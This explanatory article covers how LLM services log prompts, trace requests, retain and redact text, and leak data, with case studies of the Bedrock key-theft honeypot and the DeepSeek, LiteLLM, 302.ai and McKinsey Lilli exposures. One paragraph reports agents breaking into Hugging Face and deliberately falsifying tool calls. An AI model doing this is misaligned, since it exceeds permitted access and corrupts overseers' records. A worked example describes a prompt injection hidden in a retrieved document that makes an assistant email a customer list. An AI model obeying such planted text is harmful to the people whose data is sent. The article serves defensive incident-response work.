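# Prompt logs and shared caches in LLM services: evidence, privacy and leakage between users

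## What an LLM service records about a request

A prompt log records the text that people send to a large language model (LLM) and the text that the model returns. Companies that build products on LLMs keep prompt logs to find out why an answer went wrong, what it cost and whether somebody was misusing the service. Users paste contracts, medical letters and passwords into their prompts, so the text an engineer needs to explain a failure is often text its author wanted to keep private.

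Text can also leak to other customers without any log. LLM servers store work from one request to speed up later ones, and when customers share that stored work, one may learn something about another.

A content log includes the text of prompts, outputs or tool calls. A tool call is a model's request for the application to run a program, such as a database search. A metadata log records each request's time, account, model, number of tokens and whether it succeeded, but not its text. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token.

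### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website why a card payment failed. The bank's application receives the question and adds its own instructions, some account details and the earlier turns of the conversation before it calls a model. It usually saves the conversation in its own database so that the customer can scroll back, and that copy lasts until the bank or the customer deletes it.

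A second copy can end up in the application's ordinary logs, which the bank's engineers read when something breaks. Some companies restrict this. Under GitLab's *LLM logging*, a guide for developers of its software development platform, developers must not log user inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. A switch can lift the ban for a particular user on GitLab.com, and a single setting lifts it for an entire installation that a customer runs itself. Once the ban is lifted, the text appears in Kibana, a log search tool, where anyone with access to those logs can find it.

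Tracing software records the request next. Developers use it to collect traces for debugging, and each trace links the records of every step that one request passed through. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) opens with the typical case of an AI agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The developer wants to know whether the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries caused the delay. The trace records each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and a list of fields. If the spans include text, everyone with access to the project can read it, and if the tracing tool is a hosted service, the vendor also stores a copy.

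LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, keeps a new trace for 14 days by default and has a second tier of 400 days, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026). LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* (2025) explains that a trace moves to the 400-day tier by default when a person or program attaches feedback to it, an automation rule matches it, or someone queues it for review. Conversations that went badly are therefore likely to be among those kept for more than a year. If a developer copies a trace into a dataset for testing, the text stays indefinitely.

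Langfuse, another tracing tool, stores traces indefinitely on servers that customers run themselves unless somebody sets a limit, according to Langfuse's *Data Retention*. If the storage keeps old versions of files, the customer must remove those separately. Datadog, a general monitoring service, keeps indexed spans for 15 or 30 days but keeps any trace that somebody has viewed for the life of the account, according to its *Data Retention Periods*.

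Many companies put a gateway between their applications and the models to check keys, track spending and pick a provider for each request. *OpenTelemetry v2*, from the gateway LiteLLM, describes the trace of a single request: the incoming web call, the key check with its database lookups, a filter that looks for personal data, the model call, and a write of the usage figures to the database. The gateway can send the full trace to each of several monitoring services at once. It also resends the prompt when a model fails to answer. In LiteLLM's example, the first deployment fails four times before a fallback replies, so the prompt leaves the gateway five times, possibly for two different companies. The gateway's administrators can read any text it stores, and how long each copy lasts depends on the destination that holds it.

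The model provider receives the full text of a request even if the bank has turned off parts of its own logging, because the model can't answer without it. Providers typically keep prompts and outputs for a period set in the contract, mainly so that staff can investigate abuse. Some customers get zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. The bank can't inspect what the provider keeps, so it has to rely on the contract.

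The request finally reaches the inference server, which runs the model. The server holds the text in memory while it generates the answer, and its software may write its own request log, which the provider's operators can read. The server may also keep a prefix cache of intermediate results for the start of a prompt, which it reuses when another prompt starts the same way. The cached results usually last minutes or hours.

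### One record, with and without the text

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* include a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The model replies to the first call by requesting a weather tool, the application runs the tool, and a second call hands the result back to the model. The record of that second call looks like this:

| Field | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and requested model | chat, gpt-4 | Metadata |
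| Provider | openai | Metadata |
| Model that answered | gpt-4-0613 | Metadata |
| Limit on output tokens | 200 | Metadata |
| Input tokens | 97 | Metadata |
| Output tokens | 52 | Metadata |
| Reason the model stopped | stop | Metadata |
| Input messages | The user's question, the model's request for the weather tool with the location Paris, and the tool's result (rainy, 57°F) | Content |
| Output messages | A sentence that reports rain and 57°F | Content |

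With content capture off, the last two rows disappear and the rest stays the same. The remaining metadata is enough to work out cost and spot a slow or failing model, but not to explain a wrong answer. If the tool had returned the weather for Paris, Texas, the metadata would look almost the same.

In a forum thread, *How do you log LLM API calls without storing user prompts?*, one developer proposed storing metadata and a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text. A respondent advised against the hash. Anyone who gets hold of the log can hash likely prompts and look for matches, so a predictable message is easy to recover. For wrong answers, the respondent recommended reproducing the problem with synthetic or approved test cases. This is sensible but only works when somebody knows roughly what the user asked.

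Metadata can identify people as well. By default, LiteLLM attaches the caller's IP address and the name of the caller's key to its spans, and it advises operators in its documentation to change the list if they don't want that much in their monitoring tools. Token counts also differ between providers. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes tokens served from a cache, while Anthropic's leaves them out. If a developer puts both figures in one chart, a heavily cached Anthropic call will look almost free.

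### Content capture under the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with accompanying software, for collecting traces and other measurements from programs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that any monitoring tool can read a record from any application. As of December 2026, the conventions have their own repository, and Holloran notes that everything in them still has the status "Development", so names can change.

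Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tracing libraries should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but should let users opt in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation, and the need for different people to have access to operational data and to user data. A developer who wants the text can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as pre-production testing, or can store it elsewhere and record only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, because the company can then set separate access rules for the text.

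So content capture is off by default in the standard, and it is off in OpenTelemetry's own Python library for calls to OpenAI models. But "should" in a standard is a recommendation, and a good many products depart from it:

- OpenLLMetry, a tracing library from the company Traceloop, logs prompts and completions unless the developer turns this off, as Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings* states.
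- PromptLayer, a prompt management service, also captures message content by default.
- The traces that Cloudflare's AI gateway exports have the prompt and the completion among their standard fields, according to Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*.
- LiteLLM's newer integration follows the rule, but it does nothing until the operator switches it on. The older one puts the request and response on the trace by default, as LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* describes.

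A vendor's statement that its product "supports OpenTelemetry" therefore doesn't show whether the product records prompts. Even a single product's traces can differ depending on where they are sent. Anthropic filters sensitive fields out of the traces that its Claude add-in for Microsoft 365 sends to Anthropic, but traces that a customer directs to its own collector include prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses.

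OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* documents one variable that puts text on the trace and another that uploads text to external storage, so a developer who checks only the first may wrongly conclude that the application saves no prompts. Misspelling a variable's name can also cause problems, because software generally ignores variables it doesn't recognise. Holloran's name for the capture variable, for example, lacks a word that the official one contains. If a library has capture off by default, a developer who makes this mistake only loses some debugging data. OpenLLMetry captures prompts by default, so misspelling the variable that turns capture off leaves it on.

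### Why prompts are more sensitive than ordinary log data

An ordinary web server log has fields that a developer chose in advance, such as an address, a status code and a duration, so the developer can drop any that are sensitive. A prompt is free text, and nobody at the company knows beforehand what it will contain. The forum thread lists private messages, customer documents and internal business logic as examples. Credentials are the worst case, because anyone who reads a password or access key in a log can use it. People paste keys along with the broken code or error message that they want the model to explain. Redaction software can remove some of this material, but only what it recognises as sensitive.

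Much of the recorded text doesn't come from the user. An assistant that can search a mailbox or query a customer database receives the results as part of its next prompt, so a short question can produce a record full of other people's data. In the Paris example, the tool's harmless result appears in the same way, among the input messages of the second call.

The second call in that example repeats the user's question, because the application sends the conversation so far each time it calls the model. A password in the first message of a twenty-turn conversation can therefore end up in twenty records, and deleting one of them leaves the other copies in place.

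According to the reply in the forum thread, prompts or access tokens can also end up in logs through error messages and web headers, even when the developer never logs a message on purpose.

### Confidentiality, integrity and completeness

A log is confidential if only the people meant to read it can do so. OpenTelemetry's walkthrough starts a trace viewer with login disabled. This is reasonable on a laptop, but on a public server the same command would let any visitor read the captured prompts.

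A log has integrity if its entries stay as the system wrote them. LangChain lets customers delete up to 1,000 LangSmith traces in one request, and neither the customer nor LangChain's support staff can recover them. Someone with permission to delete traces could therefore erase the evidence of a mistake.

A log is complete if it contains every event it should. When LiteLLM answers a request from a cache of earlier replies, it creates no model-call span, so counting those spans misses answers that users received.

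A log's completeness, integrity and confidentiality can fail independently. An encrypted, unaltered log may still lack half the requests, and a complete and accurate log may be stored on a server that anyone can access. Completeness is probably the hardest to check, because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect.

Traces are especially likely to be incomplete, partly by design. To save money, tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests. OpenTelemetry also limits a span to 128 fields by default and discards the oldest first, so the tool descriptions for an agent with a hundred tools could displace the model name and the cost. LiteLLM caps the tool descriptions to prevent this. These gaps matter little to a developer investigating why a service was slow, but they matter a great deal in an audit log, which is kept to establish later who did what, even against the wishes of the people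 it records. A company that uses its traces as an audit log may find that the request it needs to examine was not in the sample.

### Leakage between requests

A provider or gateway serves many tenants, customers who share a system but must not see each other's data. Cross-request leakage happens when information from one request reaches the sender of another through shared caches, memory or logs.

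In direct leakage, a user receives another person's data. In 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations. A gateway that stores whole replies could also leak data this way if it looked them up by the wording of the question alone. If two customers asked for their account balance in the same words, the second would get the first one's answer.

In the indirect form of leakage, the attacker doesn't receive another user's text but infers something about it from a side effect such as speed. If tenants share a prefix cache, a prompt that starts like another tenant's recent prompt gets the first words of its reply sooner. An attacker can send a guess and time the reply to learn whether another customer has recently sent text that begins the same way. Sometimes timing isn't necessary, because providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, and the OpenTelemetry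 conventions have a field for that number.

When one user's text leaks directly to another, the person who sees the strange text may complain. A timing attack consists of ordinary, successful requests from a paying customer, so an investigator may see nothing suspicious even in a log that records each one accurately.

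## Stolen AWS keys and the prompts that were not logged

In the first half of 2024, the security firm Permiso kept finding the same kind of break-in at its clients. An intruder had obtained a key to the client's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The intruder was using it, at the client's expense, to call models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Anthropic's Claude and other companies' models. In almost every case, the intruder had found the key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a file that should not have contained it.

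The clients could see that a stranger was calling models, but not what the stranger was asking for. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, none of them had turned on Bedrock's invocation logging, which saves the text of prompts and responses. They did have CloudTrail, AWS's record of the commands that an account receives. One CloudTrail record that Permiso published, from July 2024, contains the user name, the key's identifier, the caller's IP address, the calling software and the model (Claude 3 Sonnet), but has no field for the prompt. It also contains an error message, because the account didn't yet have access to that model.

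### The bait key

To find out what the thieves wanted, Permiso set up an AWS account with invocation logging switched on as a honeypot, a decoy left open to attack so that researchers can watch. On 25 June 2024 Permiso put the account's key in a file on GitHub, as its clients had done by mistake, and within minutes strangers were trying it on Bedrock. AWS's automatic scanning found the exposed key the same day and suggested that Permiso fix the problem, but Permiso left the key working.

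For six weeks callers from 12 networks tried the account. On 1 August AWS noticed the key again and put it under a quarantine policy, which at that time didn't restrict Bedrock. On 5 August one caller's traffic jumped to thousands of requests. AWS blocked the misuse about 35 hours later, roughly 42 days after it began.

Over two days the honeypot recorded more than 75,000 successful model calls. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, reported that the experiment cost $3,500, mostly for those calls. The prompts came from a role-playing chat service whose operator was charging the running costs to other people's accounts. Nearly all the conversations were sexual, and a small share involved the abuse of children. The conversations also contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model past its safety limits.

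The prompt text gave Permiso a lead that the metadata did not. Almost all the calls came from one IP address in Moldova that hosted no public service. The prompts contained the names of the fictional characters, and almost every name Permiso searched for appeared on one public chat site. Permiso called this link circumstantial, which seems right, since anyone can copy a character. So even a complete content log didn't establish who was behind the traffic.

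The honeypot was also a skewed sample. One caller produced almost all of the 75,000 invocations, and callers who checked for logging before using the account may have left. Strangers did send a command that checks whether invocation logging is on. A popular program for sharing stolen keys, oai-reverse-proxy, makes this check by default and skips any key whose account logs prompts. Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, told Krebs on Security that logging therefore deters some thieves. If so, Permiso's data probably leaves out the thieves with the most to hide.

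AWS told Krebs on Security that its services had worked as designed during the experiment, and that Permiso had "deliberately disregarded security best practices" and ignored the warnings. AWS has a fair point about the six weeks, because a careful customer would have cancelled the key on the first day. But Permiso's clients had lost their keys in the same way, and the quarantine had not blocked the Bedrock calls. AWS added Bedrock to the services that the quarantine covers in early October 2024, around the time of the article.

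The *Resource Hijacking* entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques now describes thieves who sell access to Bedrock models while the account holder pays. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* reports a later case, which the security firm Sysdig investigated, where the intruder confirmed that invocation logging was off before starting to use Bedrock.

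### Bedrock's default in 2026

As of September 2026, invocation logging was still off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. When a customer turns it on, each record contains the caller's identity, the model, the token counts and the full request and response, with anything over 100 KB in a separate file. The setting covers one Region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. A company that logs prompts only in the Region where it works would have no log of the prompts a thief sends to models in another.

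Bedrock's newer web address for model requests, bedrock-mantle, has weaker default logging than the older one, bedrock-runtime. CloudTrail records metadata about every model call on the older address by default, free of charge. On the newer one, it records model calls only if the customer configures this and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Invocation logging doesn't work on the newer address. Existing alarms can also miss the newer traffic, because it appears in CloudTrail under a different service name.

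When a customer records these calls, CloudTrail copies word for word any labels that the calling program attaches to a request. AWS warns customers not to put secrets in these labels, since even a metadata log can then contain sensitive text.

### What each kind of record can answer

AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* lists the questions asked by the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents, including which prompts and files someone sent, what the model replied, and whether the application could act on the company's systems. In the team's worked example, a thief uses an AWS key from a public code repository. Invocation logging is off, so the responder can't recover the prompts or the replies.

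Companies can log more than metadata without storing the full text, either by adding a hash of each piece of text to the metadata or by keeping a redacted copy. AWS's log service can mask data in this way.

| Question | Metadata only | Metadata and hashes | Redacted text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The account or key | The account or key | The account or key, perhaps with clues in the text | The account or key, often with clues in the text |
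| When, and how much? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the user ask? | No | Only if the investigator already has the exact wording | Yes, apart from the gaps | Yes |
| What did a retrieved document tell the model? | No | Only if the investigator has the same text | Usually | Yes, if the log includes tool results |
| What did the model do next? | At most, which tools ran | Can confirm an exact suspected action | The action, often without names and addresses | The action the model requested, in full |

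The first row is weaker than it looks. Permiso's clients had records of a stranger using their own keys. AWS says that when an AI application calls another AWS service, the address and software fields in the record point to the application, so an investigator has to work out separately which user triggered the call.

Whether the logs show how much text was processed also depends on the product. AWS's sample CloudTrail records don't include token counts, which are in the invocation log. With that log off, a Bedrock customer can count calls but has to rely on totals, such as those on the bill, for the volume of text.

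### A hidden instruction in a retrieved document

Suppose a saleswoman asks her company's assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal. The application finds the proposal on a shared drive and passes its text to the model with her request. The proposal contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to email the customer list to an outside address. The model calls a database tool to get the customer list, calls the email tool to send it, and then writes a good summary. Three weeks later, a customer complains that a stranger has her details.

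The metadata log has three successful model calls a few seconds apart, with ordinary token counts. It may also show that the assistant used the database and the email tool, as it does all day. Every entry is under the saleswoman's account. An investigator who reads this log might well conclude that she sent the list herself.

Hashes help if somebody already suspects the proposal. The investigator can hash its text, search the log for the same value and learn which requests included it. The investigator has to extract the text from the file exactly as the application did and cut it into the same passages, because one extra space produces a different hash. If the application hashed each prompt as a single block, the investigator also needs the saleswoman's question, the application's instructions and the earlier conversation, word for word. If the attacker has since replaced the proposal with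 a clean version, the investigator no longer has the original text to hash and can't recover it from the log.

Redaction would probably leave the hidden paragraph in the log, because it is ordinary prose. It would probably remove the outside email address, since email addresses are among the first things redaction software looks for, and it might remove the customers' names too. The company would then know how it lost the data, but not who received it or which customers to warn. Replacing each address with its own consistent label would be a little better, because an investigator could then find other messages to the same recipient.

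The full text includes the hidden paragraph, the recipient and the list. It also clears the saleswoman by showing that she asked only for a summary. But it records only the model's call to the email tool, so the company needs the mail server's log to establish that the message was sent. The log includes the hidden paragraph only if the company has turned on capture of input messages, which include the text of retrieved documents.

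In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a timeline rebuilt from a log of more than 17,000 events, but at that point the company didn't know which model was behind them. Its later technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The company recovered these from an agent's logs on an outside computing service and matched them with its own platform logs. The evidence of the agents' reasons came from records at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files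 that the agents exchanged. The three investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also estimate that agents deliberately falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small test.

### The case against logging everything

AWS recommends turning on invocation logging. In the same article, it calls this a business decision and accepts that a company may decide against logging for privacy and legal reasons, since the log is one more store of sensitive data to protect.

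The honeypot is an uncomfortable example of the privacy problem. The chat service's subscribers presumably did not know that a security firm was recording them. Permiso read their conversations and gave the full logs to AWS and Anthropic. Some of the text concerned child abuse, which makes this easy to defend, but most of it was harmless by Ahl's account. At an ordinary company, the log would be full of messages from staff and customers who are not suspected of anything.

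A content log can also make a stolen key more useful to a thief. Bedrock delivers invocation logs only to storage in the same account and Region, so a thief whose key has broad permissions may be able to read other people's prompts there. The thief could also turn logging off. CloudTrail records that change, and AWS's responders treat it as a sign of tampering, but later prompts would not be logged.

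How much a company loses by not keeping text depends on the incident. Permiso's clients could have cancelled their stolen keys with the metadata they had. The prompts were mainly useful for understanding the thieves' business and for showing Anthropic which jailbreaks they used. In the poisoned proposal case, only the text shows what happened, and it also clears an innocent employee. Companies whose assistants read outside documents and can send messages therefore have a much stronger reason to keep the text than those that offer only a chat window.

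### Recording text only some of the time

Instead of logging all text or none, a company can record text only after it declares an incident, record a random sample, or record only when an alarm goes off. An incident that nobody notices for weeks is a hard test for all three options.

Incident-only capture means that somebody opens a named investigation, turns on content logging for the accounts involved and turns it off again on a set date. GitLab's switch for logging a single user's prompts makes this possible. Incident-only capture suits faults that keep happening. In the honeypot case, a company that started recording when AWS first sent its warning, on 25 June, would have recorded all of the chat service's traffic. A company that waited for the surge on 5 August would have recorded much of the traffic but nothing from the previous six weeks. Incident-only capture would have recorded nothing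 of the poisoned proposal, because the email went out once, three weeks before anyone opened an investigation. Robert Saul, who runs the AWS response team, writes of prompt logs and similar evidence in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025), "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist."

Sampling works well against bulk misuse but is close to useless against a single bad request. If a company keeps the text of 1% of requests, chosen at random, 75,000 stolen calls leave about 750 examples, which is plenty to recognise a role-playing service. If the company samples a share *p* of requests, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad ones is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1%, a single poisoned request has a 1% chance of being in the log, and the chance of catching at least one is about 5% for five requests and 50% for 69. A company could sample every request that involves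 outside documents and very few of the rest, but that would be full logging of its riskiest traffic.

Capture on alerts works only if the incident sets off an alarm. Stolen keys are often used in odd ways that show up in metadata. Permiso's warning signs include a long-lived key whose requests appear to come from a web browser, and one that uses commands meant only for AWS's own web console. Strangers were sending such commands to the honeypot before it was blocked, so an alarm for them could probably have started the recording early. The poisoned proposal produces no odd metadata. To catch it, the company would need software that scans every document for suspicious instructions, and this would miss any wording it didn't recognise. When an incident stays hidden for weeks, usually no alarm went off or nobody acted on it, so this method is weakest in the cases where the company most needs the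 text.

Another option is to record everything and delete it soon. This works only if the text is kept for longer than the incident goes undetected. Saul advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least their average time to detect an incident, starting with the systems that matter most. With a 30-day log, an investigator who looked at the honeypot on 6 August could have read back to 7 July, which would have covered the whole surge but not the first 12 days of misuse. The model provider may still have a copy of the deleted text from its own monitoring for misuse, depending on the contract. Keeping logs only for the average detection time would still be too short for many incidents, because many take longer than average to detect.

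## Prompt logs that leaked: DeepSeek, LiteLLM and 302.ai

Permiso's clients had logged too little to learn what the thieves were after. By contrast, in January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek kept users' chats in a log that anyone on the internet could open.

### DeepSeek's open database

Soon after DeepSeek became famous for R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, the cloud security firm Wiz checked how well the company protected its systems. Its researchers listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that faced the internet. Most looked harmless, such as the chat page, a status page and the documentation. They then looked for open ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections, beyond the two that ordinary web traffic uses. Two unusual ports were open, and both led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use for logs. The database had no password,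 and the researchers found it within minutes.

ClickHouse has a web page for running commands, so the researchers needed no special tools. They listed the tables and found one named log_stream, with more than a million entries going back to 6 January 2025. The entries included chat messages in plain text, API keys (codes that programs use in place of a password) and details of DeepSeek's internal services. One column was named span_name, which suggests that tracing software wrote the table.

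Visitors also had full control of the database, so they could have altered or deleted the log. Depending on the settings, they might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. Wiz says it chose not to test this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after hearing from Wiz, which published its findings on 29 January (Fortune, 2025).

Wiz didn't establish how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first. The number of people affected is also unclear. A million log entries would come from fewer than a million chats, because one request usually produces several entries.

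### Keys in LiteLLM's traces

The LiteLLM gateway software lets operators add custom guardrails, their own code for checking each request, for example for personal data. LiteLLM logs whatever a guardrail returns so that the operator can later see why the guardrail blocked or passed a request. The LiteLLM leak of March 2026 did not involve an intruder or an open server.

Each request carries the caller's key in an authorization header. LiteLLM keeps the headers in an internal record while it handles the call and isn't supposed to log them. But some guardrails returned that whole record instead of a short verdict, and LiteLLM logged it without removing the headers. The keys then appeared in plain text in LiteLLM's spend logs, which administrators use to track costs, and in the OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

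LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) rates the severity as high and gives the duration as unknown. LiteLLM says the bug did not let callers skip the login or reach other tenants directly. However, a contractor given access to the traces only to fix slow requests could have copied a colleague's key and used it.

LiteLLM fixed the bug in version 1.82.3, but upgrading doesn't remove keys from traces that a monitoring service has already stored. LiteLLM therefore advised operators of such guardrails to check what their systems had kept and replace any keys that might be in it.

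A more basic mistake turned up in July 2026 in a Red Hat gateway for LLM requests. According to Red Hat's *Authorization header and full chat payloads logged at hard-coded DEBUG default* (2026), the gateway always logged at debug level, which is meant for developers. It wrote every authorization header and every full chat to its standard output, which the surrounding system collects and stores. Anyone with permission to read logs in that part of the system could collect keys and conversations. The gateway had a list of headers it was allowed to pass on, but it logged all the headers before applying the list.

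### 302.ai's open storage bucket

302.ai, a service from a Hong Kong company, sells access to many companies' models through one account, so it handles the full text of its customers' prompts. On 2 August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that one of 302.ai's storage buckets, a container for files in Microsoft's Azure cloud, was open to the public.

The bucket had 17.6 million files and 22.72 terabytes of data, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Images, video and audio made up almost all of the volume, but the text was probably more sensitive. It included over 144,000 chat logs with prompts, replies, costs and times, and more than 26,000 conversation archives, some with the files that users had attached. Some of the chats included birth dates, contact details and home addresses.

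A prominent maker of sex dolls used 302.ai to run its customer support chatbot, and the bucket also contained chats from that chatbot's users, who had probably never heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews reported the problem on 11 August and found the bucket closed on 8 September, so it may have stayed open for up to four weeks after the warning. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the files, but an outside researcher cannot see who else downloaded them. Only 302.ai could check, and only if it had kept access logs for the bucket.

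### Operators' logs and users' chat history

DeepSeek's table and LiteLLM's traces were logs for operators, the people who run a service. Chat history, the copy that lets users return to old conversations, often contains the same words but needs different protection. An engineer investigating a slow reply rarely needs the user's name, so the company can remove names from the log. It can also keep only a sample of the entries or delete everything after a week. Users, however, expect their history to stay complete and exact, sometimes for years. When a user deletes a conversation from their history, a copy may remain in the operator's log until the log expires.

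Vyro AI, which makes the image app ImagineArt and two chatbots, left a log database open in 2025. The database held only about two to seven days of logs, but they came to 116 gigabytes, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025). The logs included prompts and bearer tokens, which keep a user logged in. An attacker could have used a token to take over an account and read its chat history, including conversations too old to still be in the log.

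A security flaw exposed history stored in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. On 28 February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall had an AI agent attack Lilli without a password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints, the web addresses that programs use, and 22 of them required no login. One of these saved users' searches in the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command. This allowed SQL injection, because an attacker could put their own commands in a field name.

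CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that gaining full read and write access took two hours, and its founder told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. The same database contained Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that control how the assistant answers. An intruder could have rewritten these with a single command, for instance to make Lilli include confidential material in its replies.

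McKinsey (2026) fixed the flaw within hours and said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. A sceptical commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), argues that both accounts could be true, because CodeWall counts what its agent could reach and McKinsey describes what someone accessed. CodeWall published no samples or screenshots, but it reports that the database returned live data, including an employee identifier, so the agent read at least some data. The 46.5 million is best understood as the number of messages exposed, not stolen.

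CodeWall also claims that a rewritten system prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary rightly calls this too absolute, because a database can record every change if its owner turns on change logging.

### Redaction at three points

A company can remove sensitive text from a log record before the application sends it, at a collector along the way, or when somebody reads it.

With redaction before export, the application cleans the text itself. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) clean it earlier, before the model call, so the provider, the logs and the traces all receive the same text with placeholders. Their recommended design took about 13 milliseconds per document, compared with about nine seconds for a typical model call in their traces. But every application has to do this correctly, and a single forgotten line of code, like the one in Red Hat's gateway,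 can still write out the original text.

A collector is a program that receives records from many applications and forwards them to storage. It lets a company apply one set of rules to all of those applications, but the rules only cover records that pass through it. In the LiteLLM case, a collector could have removed the keys from the traces, but only with a rule that searched inside the guardrail's response, because the keys were not in the field where headers normally go. The gateway's own spend logs would still have kept the keys.

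With redaction on reading, the system stores the full text and masks it on screen for anyone without special permission. An investigator with that permission can still read the full text, which would have helped with the poisoned proposal. The masking doesn't protect the text if a stranger can copy the underlying files, as at 302.ai.

Software can keep some data, such as authorization headers, out of its logs without scanning for it, because the data has a known name and place in the request. It is safer still to log only the fields on an approved list. Neither rule works for passwords in the text of a prompt, because they can appear anywhere in it.

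### How much redaction misses

Redaction software looks for patterns, such as the shape of an email address, or uses a trained model to recognise names and other details in context. Patterns are fast but miss names they have no rule for. Yashwant and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. The patterns found everything except the 100 referees' names. Designs that added a trained model found all 900 details.

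That perfect score came from an easy test. The CVs were short, in English and laid out the same way, and the programmers had added rules to fit them, including one to stop the software from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and 51 types of personal information. Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, was one of the designs with a perfect score on the CVs, but it found 7% of the information in the most sensitive category in *REDACT*, which includes health and religion.

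Fewer studies measure how well tools detect secrets such as passwords and API keys. OpenAI (2026) reported that Privacy Filter, a small free model that finds personal data and secrets, did very well on secrets left in code. OpenAI also wrote test sentences with a phrase such as "my password is" before the secret, after it or left out. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on 194 real credentials in one organisation's web code.

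| Detector | Test | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Personal details in CVs | 88.9% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Patterns and a trained model | Personal details in CVs | 100% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Presidio | Most sensitive personal data, 25 languages | 7% | Vats and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive personal data, 25 languages | 77% | Vats and colleagues |
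| Privacy Filter | Secrets in code | 96.5% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in sentences, phrase before | 70.8% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in sentences, phrase after | 41.6% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in sentences, no phrase | 36.1% | OpenAI |
| Best of nine scanners | Credentials in web code | 77.8% | *Secrets That Survive Everything* |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. OpenAI's figures are per token, not per whole secret. The study's first author built the best scanner in the last row, although the list of credentials came from a manual search and a language model that had no access to the scanner.

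Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 2% of them contain a secret, and its redaction software finds 95% of the secrets, which is better than most of the results above. The software would remove 19,000 of the 20,000 secrets each day and leave 1,000 in the log, so a log that goes back 30 days would hold 30,000. If the software found only 36.1%, the rate for sentences without a helpful phrase, it would miss 12,780 secrets a day.

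The number of different secrets would be lower, because people repeat themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real ChatGPT conversations about code and found 84 in which users had typed a secret that looked valid, but only 34 different keys among them. However, software that misses a key in the first turn of a conversation will probably miss it again each time the application resends that turn.

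The same study shows that a high test score on synthetic data can be misleading. Its classifier, which separated real keys from placeholders such as "insert your key here", was right 99.7% of the time on synthetic examples, but only 111 of the 209 real conversations it flagged contained real secrets.

Detectors tend to miss the same unusual formats, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. With unrelated mistakes, two detectors that each find 95% of secrets would together miss only 50 a day. All nine scanners missed 27 of the 194 credentials in web code, and the researchers found those only by hand.

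Making the software more aggressive can also increase false positives. About a quarter of the tokens that Privacy Filter marked as secrets in code were not secrets. Strings that look random, such as file hashes, can be mistaken for keys, and an engineer may need them to trace a fault. LiteLLM can mask secrets before a model call, and its documentation explains how to choose which detectors run in case developers complain that masking makes the answers worse.

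People disagree about which personal data to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the items that should always be removed, but on only 47.7% of those that depended on context. For context-dependent items, a detection rate partly measures how closely the software matches its testers' judgments.

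### Replacing values with tokens

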